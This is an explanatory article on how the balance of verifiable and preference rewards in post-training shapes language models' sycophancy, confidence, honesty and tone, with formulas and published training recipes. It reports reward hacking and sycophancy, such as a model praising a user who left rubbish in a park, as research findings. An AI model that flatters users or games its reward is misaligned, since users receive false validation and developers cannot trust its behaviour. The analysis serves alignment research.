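# How the Mix of Verifiable Rewards and Human Preference Rewards Shapes a Language Model's Character

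## What the two kinds of reward are, and what counts as character

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with a mention of the governor of Florida, a stray search query and a note about the calendar. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant.

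Much of post-training uses rewards, which are numbers that score responses. Training makes similar responses more or less likely depending on the score. A verifiable reward comes from a check against fact, such as whether the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. A preference reward estimates how much people would like the response. Many current assistants receive both. The question is whether their balance and order change how a model treats its user, including whether it flatters or admits ignorance, how sure it sounds, and how warm it is.

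### Two prompts on their way through post-training

Suppose one user asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 40, which is 820. Another writes that her boyfriend missed her birthday dinner because he was working late, and that she has ignored his messages for four days. She asks if she is right to be angry, a question that has no answer key.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example conversations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the SFT set held some 13,000 prompts. Such a set could include both a worked sum and a thoughtful letter about the boyfriend. The model picks up the manner of the examples at this stage, before any reward is used.

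In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. The reward model is trained so that the gap between two responses' scores equals the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the training data contains a lot of disagreement. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The letter about the boyfriend gets a score this way. The sum would too, but the reward model isn't given the number 820 and can only judge whether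 the response looks like one people would prefer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) serves a similar purpose without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is often the last stage of training. A program extracts the final answer to the sum, compares it with 820, and returns 1 or 0. How polite or confident the explanation sounds does not affect the score. The birthday question can't be used in RLVR because it has no correct answer for a program to check against.

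### The two objectives

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the two goals side by side. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT. RLHF maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

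with the penalty, like the reward, averaged over prompts. In words: get the highest average score from the reward model $r_\phi$, minus a charge for drifting from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The charge exists because the reward model is only a stand-in for people. A language model that optimizes hard against it will find responses that score well and that nobody would actually want, which is a case of reward hacking: earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

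RLVR maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y)\equiv a(x)]\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the reference answer and the bracket equals 1 when the response's final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. This is expected correctness, the share of sampled answers that are right.

Either kind of reward can be used with or without a drift penalty, although the formulas make the penalty look like a difference between them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) kept a penalty during reinforcement learning on maths problems, with $\beta$ at 0.04. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) dropped it to encourage exploration, and Yin and colleagues set it to zero for both kinds of reward to make their comparison fair. The choice probably still matters for character. A correctness check neither rewards nor penalizes a model's manner, so nothing in the objective of an RLVR run without a penalty discourages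 that manner from changing.

### From a score to a push

A common way to turn scores into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage, the size and direction of its push, depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

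*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. Four are enough to show the arithmetic, here with invented scores and the standard deviation of the four values themselves:

| Prompt | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, one answer right | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Sum, all answers right | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Advice, scores far apart | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.707 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
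| Advice, scores close together | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2 | 0.0707 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

When only one of the four answers is right, it is strongly reinforced. When all four are right, there is no difference to learn from, so *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The two advice rows come out identical because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If the reward model scores replies that take the user's side only slightly higher, and the four replies differ in little else, that small difference affects training as much as a large one would.

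The method also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the only response that gets a sum right happens to be curt, training reinforces its curtness along with its arithmetic. Over thousands of prompts this effect should average out, unless tone is correlated with correctness. In that case, a reward that measures only correctness can still change the model's tone.

### Rewards in between

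Many of the rewards in use fall between a string match and a model of human liking. Yin and colleagues used a small language model to grade questions from many subjects, where a right answer can take many forms. Although the grader is a model, it compares each response with a reference answer, so it sits close to the verifiable end. It gives +1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it finds no final answer, so a response that gives no answer scores worse than one that gives a wrong answer.

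For open-ended requests, developers increasingly use a judge with a rubric. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the method, a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model assesses the response on each, and a formula combines the results into a single reward. For the birthday question, the criteria might be that the reply considers the boyfriend's side and that it suggests a next step. The reward depends heavily on the judge because there is no reference answer to anchor the score. It doesn't have to track popularity, though, since whoever writes the rubric can add "tells the user when she is being unfair". Whether the reward encourages or discourages flattery therefore depends on the criteria.

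Other rewards also mix the two kinds. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, as in RLHF, but trained it on labels from a correctness rule. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists several systems that combine correctness checks with a model's judgement in one reward. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model trained only on preferences may also encode aspects of correctness. They trained a small Qwen model on chat prompts with only a preference reward, and its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training on maths prompts with a verifiable reward raised it to 79.8%.

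That experiment depends on separating the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts, which most comparisons don't do clearly. RLVR models are usually trained on maths prompts and RLHF models on conversations, so if the two behave differently, either the reward or the prompts could be the cause.

### Character and its four traits

Character here means a model's stable dispositions across conversations, which excludes a persona that a user requests in a prompt. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes character training as the part of post-training that builds such a default personality into the model's weights, and he calls it largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Four traits have been measured enough to be worth following: sycophancy, confidence, honesty and tone.

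**Sycophancy** is agreeing with or flattering users when the model should correct or disagree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early paper, defined it more narrowly, as giving responses that match the user's beliefs instead of truthful ones. Three tests for sycophancy recur in the literature.

- SycEval, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, asks maths and medical questions and then objects to the answer, in four steps that rise from plain contradiction to an invented citation. The number to watch is the regressive rate, which counts right answers that the model abandons for wrong ones.
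- The opinion tests of Ethan Perez and colleagues, from 2023, open with a user who describes their background and beliefs and then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of choices that match the user's view.
- ELEPHANT, by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, uses requests for personal advice and counts how often a reply protects the user's self-image, for instance by validating feelings without criticism or by accepting a doubtful premise. In one case a user had left rubbish bags on a tree branch in a park without bins. People online called him in the wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o commended his intention to clean up.

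The three tests have different baselines. The Perez tests offer two positions, so a model that ignored the user would still match the user's view about half the time. For ELEPHANT, the sensible baseline is human advice, and people accepted the asker's framing in 60% of replies. SycEval's headline figure of 58% also counts progressive cases, where the objection moved the model from a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects to this pooling and adds that SycEval misses flattery that leaves the answer unchanged, such as unearned praise around a correct reply. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests on the same models, but from SycEval they used only the regressive rate, which counts changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

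The sycophancy tests probably don't all measure the same thing. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the parts of another suite, Syco-bench, correlate with each other at less than 0.3. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate deferring to a claim already in the prompt from dropping a stated answer when the user objects, and trace the two to different origins. Sometimes a model is also right to agree. SycoDrift, a benchmark described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels whether each user claim is valid so that its grader does not penalize the model in those cases.

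**Confidence** is how sure the model is, or sounds. Researchers read it from a percentage the model gives or from the probability it assigns to its own answer. Calibration is how closely that figure matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 35 right, or 70%, which is a gap of 20 points. It answers another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, so the gap is zero. Calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each group, which here is 10 points. A model can have zero calibration error without being very accurate, for example by giving 50% confidence every time and being right half the time. Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", has to be measured separately, because a model can attach sensible percentages to its guesses and still never decline to guess.

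**Honesty** is saying what one believes, and accuracy is being right. A model's "belief" here means the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours another. A model that learned a wrong date in pretraining and repeats it is honest but inaccurate. A model that gives the right date when asked neutrally, but endorses a wrong one when the user seems attached to it, looks dishonest. Testing honesty directly therefore requires comparing a model's answers under neutral conditions with its answers under pressure or temptation, though a switch might be a real change of mind. Many published figures measure something looser. Ouyang and colleagues defined honesty as not fabricating information or misleading people, and counted how often a model added material absent from a text it was supposed to work from. InstructGPT did this 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, the model it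 started from. This measures how often a model invents material, but doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes.

**Tone** is the manner of a reply: its warmth, bluntness, length, formatting and hedging. The *RLHF Book* illustrates it with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one says that panic is a normal reaction before giving much the same advice. Researchers usually measure tone by having people or a judge model rate or compare replies, sometimes correcting for length and formatting. Tone has no wrong answers, and it overlaps with the other traits in ways that can distort a comparison. Sympathy without criticism counts as warmth in a test of tone and as emotional validation in ELEPHANT. ELEPHANT also counts hedged phrasing as indirectness, though good calibration may require it.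 Making a model gentler and more tentative would therefore raise its ELEPHANT score even if the substance of its advice stayed the same.

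## How published training recipes combine the two rewards

A developer who reports training on a mix of verifiable and preference rewards could mean any of three things. The developer may add both scores for the same response. The developer may assign each prompt one kind of reward and put both kinds of prompt in the same batch, so that the sum of 1 to 40 gets a correctness check and the birthday question gets a preference score. Or the developer may train on the two rewards in successive stages.

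These arrangements could plausibly affect character differently. When the scores are summed, a warm correct solution can score higher than a curt one to the same problem. When each prompt receives only one of the rewards, warmth doesn't affect the score on a maths prompt, and the two rewards interact only through their effects on the model's weights. When the rewards are applied in stages, training on the last one can undo the effects of an earlier one. Many laboratories use more than one arrangement in the same recipe.

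### Adding scores, or giving each prompt its own

Recipes that add the two rewards together appear mostly in research papers. In a simple example from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the reasoning in a group of responses to the same prompt. The researchers standardize the resulting preference scores within the group, multiply them by 0.1 and add them to a reward for correctness and format.

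When two rewards are added, the scale of each score matters. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) extracted rules from a model's explanations of why some responses beat others, had a small Llama model check new responses against the rules, and added the share of rules satisfied to an ordinary reward model's score. The share runs from 0 to 1, so they multiplied it by 10 and subtracted 7.5 to match the reward model's range. Both scores derive from preferences, but the same arithmetic applies when one of them is a correctness check.

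StepFun, a Chinese laboratory, applies the two rewards to different prompts. In the recipe for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a task-specific verifier scores responses to prompts that have checkable answers. For other prompts, a generative reward model (a language model that produces a judgement, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number) compares the response with a fixed reference response. StepFun converts the result into an estimated win rate between 0 and 1, the same range as a right-or-wrong score.

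### Checks last: from Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 (2024) with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with correctness checks, an order that proved influential. *ASTERISM* (2026), a paper on models that read images, credits Tülu 3 with naming this last stage RLVR and applying it to maths and instruction following. The institute used the same order for the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). GPT-4o rated the responses for the DPO stage on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, so honesty was an explicit criterion in the preference half of that recipe. The verifiable half was narrow. The team trained its 13B model in several RLVR runs, the last using only MATH, a set of competition problems.

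*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the order and still labels the last stage RLVR, but that stage now includes chat prompts, and a judge model, Qwen3 32B, scores the quality of each chat response between 0 and 1. General chat makes up 20% of the prompts (21,387 of 104,869) for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, and 29% (49,950 of 171,950) for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Comparing Olmo 3 before and after its "RLVR" stage therefore measures the effect of both kinds of reward.

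The preference part is smaller than it appears from those shares, because many of the chat prompts have a reference answer for the judge to compare against. One source is a set of college-level questions with answers by domain experts. Another is a set of prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, for which the team extracted reference answers. The third is WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If only the WildChat prompts lack a reference, open-ended judging covers about 7% of the prompts for Think and 11% for Instruct.

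The DPO stage also has less to do with human preferences than its name suggests. For Think, the developers took every preferred response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the gap in ability would reliably make the larger model's response better. Training a development model to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while running DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. For Instruct, they added pairs judged by a GPT model. They also capped the length difference within chat pairs at 100 tokens, because both the judge and the large-versus-small method favoured long responses and would otherwise have taught the model to be verbose.

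Putting DPO before reinforcement learning is supported by a direct comparison, which is unusual among these recipes. A 7B model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after SFT and RLVR, and 74.1 with DPO in between. The scores come from single runs on benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following, so they don't show which order gives the better character.

The team kept chat in the final stage because training only on instruction-following checks improved instruction following but lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares chat responses. The full mix kept both scores high, which the team credits to the judge's reward. Even with that reward, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 after DPO to 59.8 at the end of reinforcement learning.

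### DeepSeek-R1: a short dose of preference at the end

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps on correctness and format rewards alone. It reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The recipe for the released model, which DeepSeek sets out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), alternates imitation and reward:

1. SFT on thousands of worked solutions in a conversational style.
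2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a bonus for reasoning in a consistent language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning and 200,000 writing, factual questions and other tasks.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps. General prompts and preference rewards enter only in the final 400.

In the revised version of the paper, later published in *Nature*, DeepSeek explains that it set the limit in step 4 because it found that more training steps with a model-based preference reward may lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, the company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks at all.

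DeepSeek's prompt counts, 66,000 general and 80,000 for reasoning, make preference training look like a larger share of the mix than it was. The company used preference rewards in only the last 400 steps of the second round, or 24% of that round. If each step used 32 questions, as in the first round, those steps had room for 12,800 questions. Even if all of them were general prompts, that is less than a fifth of the general prompts listed.

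In R1's training, rules score the reasoning prompts and reward models score the general prompts. Only the language reward, the proportion of words in the intended language, applies to both. DeepSeek writes the total as the sum of a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward, which can be misread as three scores added on one response. R1 therefore combines all three meanings of "mix", with successive stages, a different reward for each kind of prompt, and one small added term.

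In this recipe, a model supplied most of the "human" preferences. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of responses, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and similar lengths. The prompt instructs the judge to correct mistakes and favour relevant, concise responses. It contains no instructions about flattery or disagreement with the user, although a judge that looks for mistakes should catch some responses that accept a false claim.

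Some of R1's manner comes from the step 1 examples rather than from either reward. DeepSeek wrote these examples in a conversational, first-person style because users find it more engaging. It attributes R1's vivid reasoning mainly to this choice, and acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. A comparison of R1 with R1-Zero would reflect the influence of these examples as well as any effect of the preference reward.

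Other labs followed the same pattern. The RLHF Book (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those that mirrored the R1 recipe, including its final mixed stage. Moonshot scaled up answer-checking rewards for Kimi k1.5 at about the same time, then added a judge with rubrics for its successor, Kimi K2.

### One stage for everything

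By December 2025 DeepSeek had dropped the late, short preference phase. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) it merged reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into a single stage of reinforcement learning. In agent tasks, the model uses tools such as web search or a code interpreter. DeepSeek's stated reason for the merger was to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erodes skills learned earlier. Training on everything at once avoids this because the model keeps practising every skill.

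The kind of reward in that stage still depends on the task. Reasoning and agent tasks get rule-based rewards, with a penalty for length. On general tasks, a generative reward model grades each response against a rubric written for that prompt. Written criteria probably leave less room for reward hacking than a single learned score does, which may explain why DeepSeek ran this reward alongside the others for thousands of steps after limiting R1's preference rewards to 400 steps.

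DeepSeek also found that the best strength of drift penalty varies by task, and that maths can do well with little or none. A laboratory can therefore also influence character without changing the data. For example, a stronger penalty on chat prompts than on maths prompts would keep the model's conversational manner closer to where it started.

Nvidia changed its order repeatedly within a year:

- For the Nemotron 3 family, the company reported in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) that training on all tasks simultaneously was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than its earlier staged approach. The smallest model nonetheless kept preference training separate. The recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) runs SFT, then reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, then RLHF.
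- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also ends with RLHF, after RLVR and a stage of software engineering.
- For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia put chat and safety into one RLVR stage together with maths, code, search and office work.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reverses the order of the first two. RLHF comes first, and training on tool use and software engineering follows.

Nvidia supports its claim about simultaneous training with benchmark scores that rise steadily during one run. The scores show that the method works, but not that training in stages works worse. The frequent changes suggest that the company has no settled view of the best order, or that the best order depends on the product. They also mean that readers can't infer a model's recipe from the Nemotron name. Nano's last reward was a preference reward and Bolt's was for completing tasks, so their characters should differ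 if the last stage has the most influence on character.

JetBrains used no preference rewards in the reinforcement learning for Mellum 2. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the training data has an unambiguous programmatic check, so the company did not need a reward model, whose noise could dominate training. Any conversational character Mellum 2 has must come mainly from pretraining and SFT, along with side effects of the checks.

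### Training specialists and merging them

Several laboratories now finish by distillation, training one model to match the outputs of others. The version they use is on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes a response itself and a teacher model then evaluates it token by token. Zhipu's formula for *GLM-5* (2026) gives each token $y_t$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

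A token's advantage is positive if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and negative if the teacher gives it a lower one. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the advantage is 1.39. Unlike GRPO, this method can discourage one flattering phrase and leave the rest of the response alone, though it can also encourage such a phrase if the teacher tends to flatter.

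GLM-5 goes through reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. Zhipu found that optimizing for one goal after another can weaken earlier skills, so it added a final distillation stage whose teachers are checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". Which reward came last matters somewhat less in this recipe, since the final stage brings back what the model learned under several of them.

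Zhipu is unusually explicit about character in describing the general stage of GLM-5's training. The goals are basic correctness, emotional intelligence (empathy, insight and a natural style), and quality on particular tasks such as translation or role-play. Zhipu puts correctness first because a polished response can still mislead if it contains factual errors. The rewards combine fixed rules, learned reward models and generative reward models. Zhipu considers learned reward models efficient but easier to exploit, and generative ones harder to exploit but noisier. It also includes responses by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

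For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage it had used for V3.2. The company trains a separate specialist for each domain, using SFT and then reinforcement learning with rewards suited to that domain. It then distils more than ten of these specialists into one model by minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek's reason is that mixing rewards in one stage, or averaging the specialists' weights, often degrades performance. Nvidia gives a related reason for adding two rounds of distillation to Nemotron 3 Ultra after its RLVR stage. With so many kinds of task in one batch, each contributes only a few examples, which dilutes what the model can learn from any of them.

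Distillation makes the balance of rewards harder to define. Each specialist has its own reward, and the weights $w_i$ determine how much each specialist counts, so no single number gives the share of preference training. Distillation could also make the student's manner vary with the type of prompt. A student that learns from a terse specialist on maths prompts and a warm one on chat prompts might end up terse in maths and warm in chat.

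DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models for V4. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained itself grades responses against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together. This needs few human annotations, but it carries a risk for the model's character, because a model slightly prone to flattery might also reward flattery when judging.

### The nominal mix and the effective mix

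Even a published count of prompts doesn't show how strongly each reward shaped the model. Suppose a GRPO training batch has 500 maths prompts with verifiable rewards and 500 chat prompts scored by a reward model. GRPO compares a group of answers to each prompt, so a maths group gives no signal if its answers are all right or all wrong. If 60% of the maths groups are like that, only 200 contribute. A reward model's scores almost never tie, so all 500 chat groups contribute. The nominal mix is 50% maths and 50% chat, but the effective mix is 29% maths and 71% chat.

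The 60% figure is plausible. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ responses, the chance that the group gives no signal is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With 16 responses per question, the number DeepSeek used for R1, a problem that the model solves 97% of the time gives no signal in 61% of groups. At an 80% solve rate, this falls to 3%. So as a model masters its maths prompts, the effective mix shifts towards preference even if the data doesn't change.

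Choosing harder problems counteracts this. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on synthetic arithmetic and found that reinforcement learning extended their abilities only when the training problems were slightly too hard for them. They recommend training on problems that a model usually fails on the first try but can solve if given many tries. Their advice is about reasoning, but following it in a mixed recipe would also raise the effective share of verifiable rewards.

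A laboratory might try to correct the balance by shrinking the chat rewards. In standard GRPO this does nothing, because dividing by the spread removes the scale. Multiplying every reward in a group by a positive constant $c$ leaves the advantage unchanged:

$$\frac{c\,r_i-\mathrm{mean}(c\,r)}{\mathrm{std}(c\,r)}=\frac{c\,\big(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)\big)}{c\,\mathrm{std}(r)}=\hat{A}_i.$$

This holds whenever each prompt has only one kind of reward. To reduce the influence of preference, the laboratory would have to use fewer chat prompts or fewer steps, or give the chat prompts less weight after computing the advantages.

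When both scores apply to one response, their relative weight matters in some groups of responses but not in others. With the weight of 0.1 from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, four correct responses with preference scores of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 get totals of 1.141, 1, 1 and 0.859. The standard deviation of these totals is about 0.1. Subtracting their mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives back the original preference scores, so the weight has no effect. The preference score therefore has little influence when a group contains both right and wrong answers, but it alone determines how the responses are ranked when all of them are right.

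DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning stage of GLM-5 divide by the spread, while DeepSeek-V3.2, Olmo 3 and the agent stage of GLM-5 only subtract the mean. Without the division, the size of the score differences matters again. The table shows this with invented scores. In each informative maths group, one of four answers is right, which gives a spread of 0.433. In the chat group, a judge gives four responses 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70, which gives a spread of 0.035. The table measures the push from a group by the spread of its advantages.

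| Training rule | Maths groups with signal | Chat groups with signal | Push per group (maths, chat) | Effective mix (maths, chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the spread | 200 | 500 | 1, 1 | 29%, 71% |
| Divide, refill from all prompts | 286 | 714 | 1, 1 | 29%, 71% |
| Divide, refill maths with maths | 500 | 500 | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% |
| Subtract the mean only | 200 | 500 | 0.433, 0.035 | 83%, 17% |

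The two middle rows show what happens when a laboratory replaces the groups without signal. If it draws replacements from the whole pool, the batch returns to full size, but most of the useful replacements are chat prompts again, so the balance stays at 29% to 71%. Only replacing maths prompts with other maths prompts restores the even split. Olmo 3's training discards groups without signal and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Before training the 7B Think model, the team also removed prompts that the model already solved in more than 62.5% of attempts, which raises the share of maths groups that carry a signal.

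The last row reverses the balance. The same data could lean heavily towards preference under R1's rule and heavily towards correctness under V3.2's. Response length also affects the balance, because Olmo 3 gives every token in a batch equal weight, so a long maths solution counts for more than a short letter of advice. These figures don't measure changes in character, since updates from different prompts can reinforce or cancel each other, but they do show that two laboratories could report the same mix of prompts and apply very different pressures.

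### What laboratories disclose

Most of the reasons laboratories give for their choices concern lost skills, reward hacking and efficiency. Zhipu's emphasis on empathy and natural style is an exception. Few of these reasons are backed by a controlled comparison like that of Yin and colleagues, so they are better evidence of a laboratory's aims than of how its model behaves. The table covers the most fully described recipes.

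| Recipe | Order after initial SFT | Rewards | Stated reasons | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Rule-based RL, more SFT, then RL with preference rewards in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Rules for reasoning, reward models for general prompts | Longer preference training may lead to reward hacking | Share of general prompts in those 400 steps |
| *Olmo 3* (Think) | DPO, then mixed RL under the name RLVR | Checks for maths, code and instructions, a judge for chat | DPO gives a better starting point; mixing limits over-optimization | Little, since data and code are public |
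| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | One mixed RL stage, after SFT on specialists' outputs | Rules for reasoning and agent tasks, rubrics for general ones | Balance between domains, less forgetting | Share of general prompts |
| *GLM-5* | Reasoning RL, agent RL, general RL, then distillation | Right-or-wrong scores for reasoning; rules and two kinds of reward model for general prompts | Distillation recovers skills lost between stages | Weights of the general rewards, proportions of the teachers' prompts |
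| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | One RLVR stage that includes chat and safety, then two rounds of distillation | Different for each task | Mixing many tasks dilutes the signal from each | Share of each domain in the RLVR stage |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Separate RL for each specialist, then distillation | Rules where answers are checkable, otherwise rubrics that the model itself applies | Mixed RL often degrades performance | Weight of each specialist |

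## The view that each kind of reward pushes character its own way

On the simplest view, the mix matters because each kind of reward teaches a different habit. People like to hear that they are right, so preference rewards teach a model to agree with them. A correctness check gives full marks to a lucky guess and none to an admission of ignorance, so verifiable rewards teach a model to guess, and perhaps to attend to whatever does the grading. Shifting the balance toward one kind of reward would then reduce one set of faults and increase the other.

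### How a preference for agreement becomes a habit

Ajeya Cotra in 2021, and later Ethan Perez and colleagues, suggested that flaws in human preferences could make models sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of this by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used the labels to predict which response people chose. They were right for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. When the team optimized responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy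 increased and others decreased.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when to expect a rise and when a fall. Their definition covers only prompts that convey a false belief, either outright or through the framing, as when a user asks why experts lie about climate change. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the belief in prompt $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. The sycophancy of a model $\pi$ is its average rate of endorsement on such prompts:

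$$S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big].$$

This is narrow because it excludes unearned praise that doesn't endorse anything false, as well as mistakes the model makes without a cue from the user.

The next step uses a standard result about the RLHF objective. For a fixed reward $r$ and drift penalty $\beta$, the model that maximizes the objective is

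$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score. ($\beta$ is the price of drifting, as before. Shapira and colleagues use the letter for its reciprocal.) Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the rest. The agreement rate then changes by

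$$p^*-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

So agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the drift penalty is high and training moves the model only a little, this depends on whether agreeing responses have the higher average score. We call the difference in average scores the tilt of the reward. The factor $p(1-p)$ also matters, because optimization has very little to amplify when a model almost never agrees with a given false claim.

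Under strong optimization, the tilt can be misleading. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, the excellent ones, score 10. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and with a drift penalty of 10 it becomes slightly more common. With a penalty of 1, the model shifts heavily toward the few excellent corrections and rarely agrees. Agreement can likewise become more common despite a lower average if a few flattering responses score extremely well.

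### Where the tilt comes from

Optimization amplifies the tilt toward agreement but doesn't create it. Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to comparisons in which one response agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. A comparison between two agreeing responses can't favour agreement. If there were unlimited comparisons and the reward model fit them exactly, the tilt would equal the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, averaged over these mixed pairs.

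The average log odds can favour one kind of response even when raters choose the other kind more often. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because some agreeing responses are awful. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log odds are about −0.1, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. Evidence that people usually prefer agreement therefore doesn't establish that the learned reward will favour it.

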